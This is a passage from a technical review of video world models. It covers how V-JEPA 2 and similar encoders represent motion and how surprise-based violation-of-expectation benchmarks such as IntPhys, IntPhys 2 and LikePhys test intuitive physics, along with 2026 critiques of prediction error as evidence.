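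Resolution mattered more than encoder size. When the encoder was trained along with the language model, enlarging it from 300 million to a billion parameters raised the average score by 0.6 points, and raising the resolution from 256 to 512 pixels added another 2.1.

For their final system, Assran and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 88.5 million examples. They compared it with PerceptionLM, an 8-billion-parameter model built with a similar recipe:

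| Test | V-JEPA 2 system | PerceptionLM |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| MVP | 44.5% | 39.7% |
| TempCompass | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| TemporalBench | 36.7% | 28.3% |
| TOMATO | 40.3% | 33.2% |
| TVBench | 60.6% | 63.5% |
| MVBench | 73.5% | 77.1% |

Many MVBench questions can be answered from a single frame, so a motion-sensitive encoder has little advantage there. That does not explain the loss on TVBench, whose designers tried to remove such shortcuts.

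*VL-JEPA* (2025) describes a model that takes V-JEPA 2's tokens and a question and learns to predict a numerical representation of the answer's text, instead of writing the answer word by word. A decoder turns the prediction into words when a task requires them.

### What the features contain

Question-answering scores cannot show whether video features help because they contain physical information or for some other reason. Joseph and colleagues looked for this information directly by training probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2. For exact measurements, they simulated 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. They made another 280 clips of a ball accelerating from rest.

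Probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network, at a transition the researchers call the "Physics Emergence Zone". Probes also began to separate possible from impossible clips there.

In earlier layers, information about direction was spread across patches, and no single patch held enough to identify it, but at this depth individual patches also began to hold enough. After this transition, a probe trained to identify direction in one half of the frame also worked on the other half, which suggests that the network had begun to represent direction independently of position.

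Each patch draws information from others through a mechanism called attention. To test whether this stage matters, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between patches close together in space and time, only in the layers around the transition. The share of variation in direction that a probe could explain fell from 97% to 14%, while accuracy at recognizing objects in still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. The transition therefore depends on comparing nearby patches over short intervals, which is a sensible way to detect motion.

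A physics engine uses acceleration to update velocity and velocity to update position. In these networks, however, acceleration was readable as early as velocity, with no sign that the network derived one from the other. The subspace for direction also overlapped slightly with the one that distinguishes possible from impossible clips, but no more than two random subspaces of the same sizes would.

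Editing the network's representation of direction also proved difficult, whereas a physics engine would need a change to only one stored velocity. Joseph and colleagues trained a series of probes, each on the information that the previous ones had left behind, and used them to push the activations towards a chosen direction. According to a separate probe, the represented direction was 83 degrees from the target on average before editing. Editing with one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and editing with 20 reduced it to 12.

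These findings come from two families of masked video encoders, and diffusion models may store motion differently. The simulated ball is also an easy case. The same transition appeared in CLEVRER, a set of simulated scenes with several colliding objects, but linear probes explained well under half of the variation in each object's velocity.

The layer results matter in practice because developers usually connect the language model to the encoder's final output, where the physical signals are weaker than in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Wan2.1, where layer 20 worked best, although the choice of layer changed accuracy by less than two points.

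### Why readable information can go unused

A language model can ignore a quantity that a probe predicts easily, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of that quantity, while the language model's training captions and questions may never require it.

Researchers have found this with still images as well as video. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that simple probes could read the tested properties of diagrams from a model's vision encoder, and that this information reached the language model, but the model still answered incorrectly. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed when the image did. Across six models, probes on the vision encoders separated altered from original images with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' answers changed in fewer than one case in seven. The researchers chose these cases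 because the output was insensitive to the image, so the result shows where the failure occurs but not how common it is.

Benchmarks can hide a model's failure to use the image. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) progressively blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of the models' answers never changed and still received credit.

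The clearest evidence for video world models comes from *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026), which tested whether a model based on V-JEPA 2.1 could tell if one copy of a clip was moving faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The researchers traced information about speed from the encoder to the answer in two models, one trained on ordinary captions and questions and the other also trained on specially altered clips.

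| Where they measured | Ordinary training | With altered clips added |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the frozen encoder | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe after the projector | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe inside the language model, where it produces the answer | 47–54% | about 96% in later layers |
| The model's answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

With ordinary training, the information reached the language model but had almost no effect. In 89% of cases, changing the speed of a clip left the model's answer unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training material. Captions name only a few features of a clip, and a model can answer most questions from a single frame, so it gains little by using speed.

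To fix this, they create examples in which only the change determines the answer. A clip of someone opening a rice cooker shows someone closing it when played backwards. Both versions contain the same objects, but the correct answers are opposite.

The arithmetic shows why this works. Let *c* be the average of the encoder's features for the two versions and *d* half their difference. The features are then *c + d* for the original and *c − d* for the reversed clip. Suppose the language model scores "opening" by weighting the features with *g*, and answers "opening" if the score is positive:

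*score(original) = g·c + g·d*

*score(reversed) = g·c − g·d*

If *g·c* is 2 and *g·d* is 0.5, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, and the model answers "opening" both times because it is relying on the presence of a rice cooker. Training on both versions penalizes this. If the model can adjust the two terms independently, the loss is lowest when *g·c* is zero, so the change decides the answer. The training data doesn't have to include the counterpart of every altered clip, as long as each scene appears equally often with each answer. The speed examples had no counterparts.

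The encoder still limits what this training can achieve. Kim and colleagues trained a SigLIP-based model on the same altered clips, and by the end of training it reached 55.7% on the speed questions, against 98.7% for the V-JEPA version. SigLIP processes each frame separately, so reversing a clip changes the order of its tokens but not their content.

Accuracy also improved on questions from other sources, rising by 62.9 points on the speed questions in TOMATO, an independent benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that Assran and colleagues used, V-JEPA-LM scored 57.6% on MVP, compared with 44.5% for theirs, after training on 4.5 million examples instead of 88.5 million. It scored lower on PerceptionTest, at 75.0% against 84.0%, although the two teams used different parts of that test. Most of the altered clips teach the order and timing of events but not the physics behind them,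 so a model can learn to recognize a clip running at double speed without learning why a rolling ball slows down.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the trained model relied on the speed information by removing eight speed-related directions from its visual tokens. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of speed changes fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, but only to 97.2% when they removed a random set of directions with the same total strength.

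## Surprise as a test of intuitive physics

Researchers can also test a video world model without a language model attached by measuring its surprise, the gap between what it predicted and what the video then showed. If the model has learned that objects persist when hidden, its surprise should be higher when a ball vanishes behind a screen than when it rolls out the other side.

### Computing surprise

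*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, by Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, describes the procedure for V-JEPA:

1. The program cuts the clip into overlapping windows, usually of 16 frames, with a new window starting every two frames.
2. The encoder reads the opening frames of a window (the context), and the predictor estimates the representations of the remaining frames.
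3. The target encoder reads the whole window, and the program keeps its representations of those remaining frames.
4. The surprise for the window is the L1 distance between the estimate and the target:

*Sₜ = ‖ P(E(xₜ)) − Ē(yₜ) ‖₁*

Here *xₜ* is the context of the window that starts at frame *t*, *yₜ* is the rest of the window, and the networks *E*, *P* and *Ē* are the same as in V-JEPA's training loss. A window typically covers two to five seconds. The same steps work for a network that predicts pixels, such as VideoMAE v2, with the real pixels as the target.

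The method assumes that a model whose predictions follow real physics will have lower surprise on possible videos than on impossible ones (*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, 2025). But some scenes are harder to predict than others, so a surprise score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### Matched pairs and sets of four

Developmental psychologists designed the violation-of-expectation test for infants, who cannot answer questions. An experimenter shows an infant two nearly identical scenes, one physically impossible, and records how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, this suggests that it broke an expectation. Infants may also look longer at a scene because they like its appearance, so experimenters usually let them get used to similar scenes first.

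The version for AI uses matched pairs of possible and impossible videos, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the impossible video produces more surprise. Guessing gives 50%. Matching does not rule out visual biases, however. If a ball that changes course is always harder to predict than one that rolls straight, a model can get a pair right or wrong for reasons unrelated to physics.

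Benchmark designers therefore use sets of four. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, give the example of a silver ball rolling down a path that may have a brick obstacle on it:

| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Impossible | Possible |
| Clear path | Possible | Impossible |

Each kind of motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. Suppose that rolling straight on adds *s* to the surprise, changing course adds *c*, and breaking the laws of physics adds *v*. The impossible video then exceeds the possible one by:

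*with the brick: s − c + v*

*without the brick: c − s + v*

The brick's own effect is the same in both videos of its pair, so it cancels in the difference. If the model has learned nothing about solidity, *v* is zero and one difference is positive and the other negative, so the model gets exactly one pair right, which is the chance score. It gets both right only if *v* is larger than the gap between *s* and *c*.

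This design cancels visual effects of the scene or the motion, but not a flaw that appears only in impossible videos, such as a trace left by the software that made them. Such a flaw would have exactly the same effect as *v* and look like knowledge of physics.

### Scoring pairs and single videos

A clip has many windows, and Garrido and colleagues combine them by taking either the average surprise or the maximum. The better choice depends on the comparison, as these invented numbers show:

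| Clip | Surprise in four windows | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain room, possible | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain room, impossible | 0.50, 0.50, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Crowded room, possible | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Within the plain room, the impossible clip has both the higher average surprise and the higher maximum. Across rooms, the possible clip in the crowded room has the highest average, but the impossible clip still has the highest maximum. The maximum can fail in matched pairs, however, because surprise jumps by the same amount in both clips when an object enters the scene. If that jump is larger than the one from the violation, the two maxima are equal. The jump cancels when the averages are compared.

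The actual differences in surprise are small. For object permanence on IntPhys, a benchmark of simple simulated scenes, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56. Impossible clips scored only about 0.008 higher on average than their possible partners, while the standard deviation among possible clips was 0.016, about twice as large.

Garrido and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the private test set of IntPhys, which has 3,600 videos per property. The single-video error is the probability that a randomly chosen possible clip gets a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen impossible one, so guessing gives 50% error in both settings.

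| Property | V-JEPA, pairs (average) | V-JEPA, pairs (maximum) | V-JEPA, single (average) | V-JEPA, single (maximum) | People, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 4.4% | 39.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

V-JEPA is nearly perfect on pairs but gets a fifth to a third of single-video comparisons wrong, though people recruited online did slightly worse. Most of the single-video errors involve hidden events. When each video is scored by its maximum surprise, the error for continuity is 7.8% if the violation happens in plain view and 43.9%, close to guessing, if it happens behind a screen. People also made more errors when the violation was hidden, 47% compared with 28% in plain view.

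### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

For their main results, Garrido and colleagues scored pairs from three benchmarks that were not used to train V-JEPA. The public part of IntPhys has about 360 simulated videos and covers object permanence, continuity and shape constancy. GRASP has about 4,000 simulated videos and covers ten properties, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel-lab has about 4,000 videos of real objects and covers permanence, gravity and solidity.

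V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. It was the only model to clearly beat untrained networks on all three, while VideoMAE v2 and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above those networks. Because the language models produce only text, the researchers tested them differently, giving them both videos and asking which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. Both language models are now several generations old.

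The comparison with untrained networks matters because some benchmarks contain unintended clues to the answers. On GRASP, a benchmark designed for judging one video at a time, networks with random weights reached 58% on questions about support.

To separate the properties, the researchers trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the properties on which it was significantly better:

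| Property | Benchmark | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
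| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's results on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures occur because V-JEPA handles only a few seconds of video at a time. Those tests open with footage that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, and that footage is outside the window by the time the object drops. For collisions and solidity, Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos contain too few clear interactions between objects, or that the frame rate is too low to capture them.

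The weakness on colour may be partly due to how the test defines intuitive physics. Maes and colleagues ran a similar test on LeWorldModel, their small latent-prediction model that learns from recorded actions. In three simulated environments, its surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a random position, but rose little, and not significantly, when an object changed colour. They see this as a good sign because the model was more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. In GRASP, the same insensitivity would count as a failure to understand that objects keep their colour.

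### Choosing how much the model sees

The number of context frames affects the results. For every model, Garrido and colleagues chose the best number for each property using the same videos that they scored, and they describe the results as the maximum attainable performance. Because infants aren't told which property is being tested, the researchers also tried one setting for everything, with two frames of context and 14 to predict. V-JEPA's scores dropped slightly but stayed well above chance. GRASP scores were the most sensitive to this choice, even for untrained networks, so the 66% is probably somewhat too high.

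IntPhys didn't need this tuning. For each starting frame, the program computed surprise with several context lengths and kept the smallest value. If a ball rolls into view in the fourth frame, two frames of context don't show it but six do, so the smallest value stays low. A violation late in the window comes after even the longest context, so the smallest value stays high.

### What V-JEPA needed to learn

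Garrido and colleagues then retrained V-JEPA with parts of the recipe changed, and scored each version on IntPhys.

Changing which regions were hidden made little difference to IntPhys scores. Hiding scattered patches at random, instead of V-JEPA's usual large blocks, lowers scores on ordinary video classification by about 20 points, but it lowered IntPhys scores by only about 5. Hiding the last quarter of every clip in addition to the usual blocks, which is closer to forecasting, gave slightly worse results than the blocks alone.

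The source of the training videos mattered more. A model trained only on Something-Something v2, short clips of people handling objects, scored near chance. Kinetics, which shows human activities, gave better results, and the instructional videos in HowTo100M gave the best. HowTo100M is by far the largest, with about 15 years of footage compared with three months for the other two combined, so the researchers trained on random fractions of it while keeping the amount of computation constant. With 0.1% of the videos, or 128 hours, the model was still right on more than 70% of pairs for every property. Training on a short excerpt from the middle of every video worked less well than training on a few whole videos.

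Larger encoders did better, but one with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%. The researchers conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, and that predicting in an abstract representation space is key to this learning.

### IntPhys 2

With IntPhys nearly solved, the same group at Meta built a harder benchmark. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, rendered with the game software Unreal Engine in realistic settings with moving shadows. In every test, something passes out of view, either behind an object or because the camera turns away. The tests cover permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). The main set has 253 scenes of four videos each. Bordes and colleagues keep the answers private for a held-out set of 344 videos, and the remaining 60 videos are for calibration.

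Three people rated each video on a four-point scale, and a majority vote gave the human answer. People were right on 96.4% of the main set.

| Model | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAE v2 | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% |

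V-JEPA 2's lead is uncertain. The main set has 506 pairs, and a model that guessed would usually score within about 4 points of 50%. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, which is outside that range but was its best result from roughly a dozen settings. The held-out set has 172 pairs and allowed only one run. Guessing there would usually score within about 7.5 points of 50%, so V-JEPA 2's 56.4% could be luck. The comparison with people also favors the world models, which picked the impossible video from a matched pair, while people judged each video alone. The world models stayed near chance on single videos.

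Bordes and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memory. Objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2 than in earlier benchmarks, and a model that reads 16 frames at a time must either skip frames, which makes motion jerky, or lose the frames from before the object disappeared. Scores were close to chance with fixed cameras too, and V-JEPA 2 did better when the camera moved (62.4%, against 54.8% with a fixed camera), so camera motion is not the main problem.

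The language models were sensitive to details that people ignore. Their scores changed with the wording of the prompt, and most did worse when they received more frames.

### LikePhys: surprise for diffusion models

The training loss of diffusion models, which is the squared error in estimating the added noise, can serve as a measure of surprise even though these models do not produce a single prediction to compare with the real footage. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) averages this loss over ten noise levels for a finished clip. A low average suggests that the model assigns the clip a high probability.

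The link to probability comes from a bound. Up to a constant, the average denoising loss is at least as large as the negative log-probability of the video:

*loss(x) ≥ −log p(x) + constant*

This does not prove which of two clips is more probable, because the gap between the two sides could differ between them. The gap is more likely to be similar when the clips are nearly identical, which is one reason to use matched pairs. Matched pairs also connect the method to forecasting. A video's probability is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. If two clips start identically, the first factor is the same for both, so the more probable clip is the one with the more probable continuation.

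Yuan and colleagues made videos with the 3D software Blender. The videos cover 12 scenarios, including colliding balls, a swinging pendulum, a waving flag, a running tap and a moving shadow. Each scenario has ten variations in objects and settings, and each variation includes valid clips and clips with one deliberate physical violation, such as a ball that bounces higher than the point it fell from. Both clips in a comparison receive the same noise and the same short caption.

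The score, called Plausibility Preference Error, is the share of valid–invalid pairs in which the valid clip has the higher loss, averaged over the variations. Suppose two valid clips have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and three invalid clips have losses of 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15. In only one of the six possible pairs does the valid clip have the higher loss (0.12 against 0.11), so the error is one in six, or 17%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

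| Model | Average error | Pendulum | Waving cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6% | 21.7% | 77.1% |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 43.8% | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 43.8% | 31.7% | 22.9% |
| LTX | 44.7% | 68.3% | 48.6% |
| Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 48.2% | 63.3% | 81.4% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% |
| Mochi | 51.9% | 65.0% | 82.9% |
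| ModelScope | 52.9% | 66.7% | 84.3% |
| ZeroScope | 53.3% | 58.3% | 84.3% |
| AnimateDiff SDXL | 56.0% | 70.0% | 82.9% |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 51.7% | 78.6% |

Newer and larger models generally rank higher, and errors fell when the models processed more frames. Changing the caption, or how strongly it steers the model, made little difference. Only 0.2 points separate the top three models, so their order means little. On average, even the best models do only slightly better than guessing, but results vary widely between scenarios. For example, the larger version of Wan2.1 is right on most pendulum pairs and wrong on most draped-cloth pairs.

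Seven of the 12 models had lower losses on the invalid waving-cloth clips about 81% of the time or more, well above the 50% error expected from guessing. In some of the invalid clips, part of the cloth freezes. A still patch is easier to denoise than a fluttering one, so the loss may have measured how simple the clip was. Yuan and colleagues mention this bias toward simple visuals as a possible cause of errors near or above 50%.

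To check whether the score matches human judgment, they had each model generate 120 videos of the same scenarios and asked people to rate how well the videos followed physics. The human ranking of the models and the ranking by Plausibility Preference Error had a Kendall's tau of 0.44, which means the two rankings put about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. Using language models to judge the generated videos gave 0.39 at best. The error was nearly unrelated to how attractive the videos looked. With only 12 models, the advantage over the language-model judges is slight.

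### Is predicting representations what matters?

The first V-JEPA results suggested that networks learn intuitive physics when they predict abstract representations but not when they predict pixels. The evidence was mostly one comparison, between V-JEPA and VideoMAE v2, which also differ in their training data.

Bordes and colleagues retested a wider set of models on the first IntPhys:

| Model | What it predicts | Score on IntPhys pairs |
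|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed pixels | 85.4% |
| VideoMAE v2 | Pixels | 59.4% |

Nvidia's Cosmos-4B predicts the output of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the picture, so Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. It scored within two points of V-JEPA 2, which predicts learned representations. V-JEPA 2 scored 11 points lower than its predecessor, despite training on about 11 times as many videos. A model can therefore score well without predicting learned representations, and predicting them does not guarantee the best score.

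Training to forecast does not fully explain the scores, because V-JEPA scored highest and, like VideoMAE v2, learns by filling in patches. Cosmos does learn to predict the future, but the gap between it and VideoMAE v2 could equally come from model size, training data or working with compressed video instead of raw pixels. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time.

The evidence from other diffusion models is mixed. When Yuan and colleagues applied their denoising test to IntPhys, Hunyuan T2V was right on 69.5% of pairs and the other eight models on 49–56%. Their method gives the model a caption but not the opening frames, and scores the whole clip, so the results are not directly comparable with Cosmos's. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes to label IntPhys 2 videos as possible or impossible. Accuracy was roughly 55–68% across the networks, and diffusion models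 did about as well as encoders such as V-JEPA 2. These scores do not show whether the networks use information about physical plausibility in their own predictions.

V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys now looks less impressive. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) rebuilt IntPhys to remove what they call a rendering shortcut. On the new version, their own world model was right on 70.8% of pairs, which is well above chance and about the same as the best models they tested, including V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 had scored 87.2% on the original, so the shortcut probably raised its score and may have raised V-JEPA's too.

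### Scores in 2026

The highest IntPhys 2 score of 2026 appears to be 93.3%, close to the human level. It came from *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026), which used four image encoders that had never trained on video, rather than a video world model. Each encoder turns every frame into a single list of numbers, so a clip becomes a path through the space of possible lists. The method measures how irregular the path is, such as how sharply it turns or how much its step size varies, and labels the clip with the more irregular path impossible.

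Individually, the four encoders were right on 58.8% to 61.7% of pairs, and a majority vote reached 77.5%. The 93.3% comes from following whichever encoder gives the most extreme score. For this rule to reach that figure, each encoder's confident answers must be nearly always right and its other answers no better than guesses. The figure is also close to the result of counting a pair as solved if any encoder was right, which would be about 98% if their errors were independent.

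The paper's scores by difficulty level add to the doubt because they cannot average to its overall scores. VOneNet, the best single encoder, scored 61.7% overall but between 50.0% and 52.9% at each of the three levels. The majority vote was below 70% at every level, which is also too low to match its overall score.

Even if the scores are right, they are weak evidence of learned physics. Internò and colleagues call their measure a correlate of plausibility and do not claim that the encoders represent physics. A clip played backwards traces the same path, so the measure could not distinguish a glass shattering from fragments assembling into a glass. Internò and colleagues also applied the measure to V-JEPA 2's features, where it scored 59.5%, two points above V-JEPA 2's surprise score.

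Nothing comparable has appeared for video world models. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), linear probes on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips only about 58% of the time. The paper also tests whether the model's prediction error detects violations of physics. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the error must also be concentrated at the place and time of the violation.

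Villar-Corrales and colleagues extended the method to sound with a benchmark called IntPhys-X. In one task, a model receives a recording and must choose which of two videos shows the same number of drum strikes. Their world model, AVJ-WM, predicts future sound and video together, and the researchers score each option by how much it reduces the prediction error.

On real recordings, AVJ-WM picked the right match this way 80.7% of the time for counting and 88.2% for synchronization, better than any other model tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (78.2% and 76.2%). On simulated versions of the same tasks, it scored 48.0% and 43.5%, no better than guessing, while people scored 98.7% and 95.0%. The researchers describe the simulated clips as unlike the model's training data, so its surprise was a useful guide only for footage that resembled that data.

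## Whether prediction error measures physical implausibility

Violation-of-expectation tests infer that a model has learned a physical rule if its prediction error, or surprise, is higher for a clip that breaks the rule than for a matched possible clip. This follows only if the violation causes the extra error, rather than some other difference between the clips, such as how suddenly an object moves. The error should also appear where and when the violation becomes visible. Judging a single clip without a matched partner further requires that a given amount of error mean the same thing across scenes. Studies in 2026, mostly using V-JEPA 2, examined each of these conditions and found problems with all of them.

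### A sphere above a platform or a gap

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026), Anton Hristov, Aleksandar Slavov and Vasil Vasilev tested whether the extra error comes from the violation. They used Kubric, a program for simulating and rendering scenes, to make clips of a sphere falling towards a small platform. The platform is either solid or split by a gap below the sphere, and the sphere either stops at platform height or continues down to a lower surface.

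| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

They made 256 versions of this scene, varying the sphere's size and position, the camera and the colours. They rendered each of the four cases in its original colours, with a hue shift throughout, and with a hue shift that begins partway through, for a total of 3,072 four-second clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip, while the sphere was still falling, and predicted the other three. The stopping and falling clips for each setting are identical during that first second, so the model makes one prediction for both, and their scores differ only because of what happens afterwards.

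The design is a set of four, like those in IntPhys 2, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that stopping adds *s* to the surprise, falling adds *f*, and breaking a law of physics adds *v*. The impossible clip then exceeds the possible one by:

*platform: f − s + v*

*gap: s − f + v*

With the original colours, the measured differences were −0.0067 on the platform and +0.0069 over the gap. Stopping produced the higher error in both settings, even on the solid platform, where the sphere should stop. If *v* is the same in both settings, adding the two equations gives a *v* of about 0.0001, while *s − f* is about 0.0068, nearly 80 times as large. With the lasting hue shift, *v* is slightly below zero. Each measured difference is uncertain by about 0.0007, so there is no sign of an effect from the violation itself. The estimate is rough because the two platforms also cast different shadows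 and hide different parts of the sphere.

Anyone who tested only the gap would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported objects to fall. A model that simply extrapolated the fall would produce the same pattern, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

To test whether prediction error can identify single clips as possible or impossible, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev chose the error threshold that best separated the two kinds of clip in 24 other scenes, then applied it unchanged to the 256 new clips. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips that fall below the threshold and the share of impossible clips that fall above it. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen impossible clip has a higher error than a randomly chosen possible one.

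| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy | Impossible clip ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 8% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 88% |
| Average | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 50% |

The threshold flagged every lawful landing on the platform. No other threshold would have worked there, because the score ranks the platform cases backwards. Reversing the score would correct that ranking but make the ranking of the gap cases wrong.

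The experiment covers one kind of simulated scene, with a few cameras and colours. It tests solidity, one of the properties on which the original V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks. V-JEPA did much better on object permanence, and that result might hold in a similar experiment. Still, the experiment shows that a model's error can depend almost entirely on how an object moves and hardly at all on whether the movement is physically possible.

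### What else raises and lowers the error

Two further controls used a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 and videos from Physion++, a benchmark about hidden properties such as mass. For each window of 16 frames, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev made still versions that repeat a single frame. The still versions had higher average error than the originals, even though nothing happens in them and they should be the easiest clips to predict. In a typical video, about 84% of the windows had error no higher than the average of their own still versions.

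Shifting the hue of a whole window or darkening it instead lowered the average error, although neither change affects the physics. Applying the same changes only to the last four frames had no clear effect.

These controls have two weaknesses. The scoring program lets the encoder read all 16 frames, including the ones the predictor is supposed to predict. The videos also contain no impossible events, so the controls show what the score responds to but not how often it leads to a wrong verdict.

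Similar tests on three world models that learn from recorded actions gave mixed results. In PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block, each model's error rose when the researchers supplied the opposite of the correct action, so the models use the action to predict. But a hue shift raised the error more. For DINO-WM, the hue shift added about 0.050 and the wrong action about 0.003. The developers of LeWorldModel, another of the three, had found that its surprise barely rose when an object changed colour. In PushT, recolouring the block to match the agent gave LeWorldModel a higher error than an equally large change to orange in 233 of 256 episodes. The agent, block and goal each have their own colour, so colour may carry useful information in this task.

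V-JEPA 2's representation contains some information about physical plausibility. A linear probe on it separated possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips about 58% of the time, compared with 49% for the same kind of probe on VideoMAE v2 and 50% for one on simple colour and motion statistics. On clips with unaltered colours, its accuracy was only 55%, and its lead over the simple statistics was no longer certain. By contrast, a probe on V-JEPA 2 identified which of four colour treatments a clip had received 98% of the time.

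Information that a probe can detect may not show up in the model's prediction error. The error adds up differences across the whole representation, so large differences in movement or appearance can hide a weak signal about physics.

### Where in the clip the error arises

Surprise scores normally average over the whole frame, but a violation may be brief and occupy only a small part of it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, by Yanbin Xu and Ming Bo Cai, measures surprise only where and when the violation is visible.

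For each matched pair of clips, Xu and Cai find the first frame in which the outline of the relevant object differs. From that frame on, they mark every patch containing a pixel that belongs to the object in one clip but not in the other. The local score is the impossible clip's error minus the possible clip's error, averaged over the marked patches. The global score averages the same difference over all patches.

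In one pair, the local score was correct at +0.069, but the global score was wrong at −0.017. If the marked patches made up 5% of the total, they would add only 0.0035 to the global average, and a difference of −0.021 across the other 95%, where nothing impossible happened, would be enough to make the global score wrong. In another pair, the global score was correct by 0.0007 but the local score was wrong by 0.032, so the correct global result came from parts of the picture unrelated to the violation.

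Xu and Cai then counted such disagreements over 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a set of simple simulated scenes:

| | Global score right | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The global and local scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs. This is less striking given that the model, a small V-JEPA partway through training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children, did no better than guessing. The global score was right on 44% of pairs and the local score on 47%, and two independent guesses would disagree half the time.

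The comparison between fully trained models is more useful. On continuity, a V-JEPA trained on another set of head-camera recordings scored about 80% with the global method but 54% with the local one, so most of its apparent success came from outside the marked patches. The original V-JEPA, trained on 2 million videos, scored about 68% globally and 73% locally. On inertia, all four models that Xu and Cai tested scored below 50% with both methods.

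Localizing the error also does not solve the problem of the platform and the gap. The marked region includes the places where the object appears in the possible clip, so a physically possible movement that is hard to predict can still produce more error there than an impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this is why some of their local scores favoured the wrong clip, but they have not tested it.

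### Measuring a path instead of an error

GEOPHYS, the method of Internò and colleagues that reached 93.3% on IntPhys 2, measures how irregular a clip's path through an image encoder's representations is. If *zₜ* is the representation of frame *t*, each step along the path is *vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ*. The method calculates five quantities:

- how much the length of the steps varies
- the average angle between one step and the next
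- how much that angle varies
- the average squared size of the change from one step to the next
- the error of a linear formula that predicts each frame's list from the previous few

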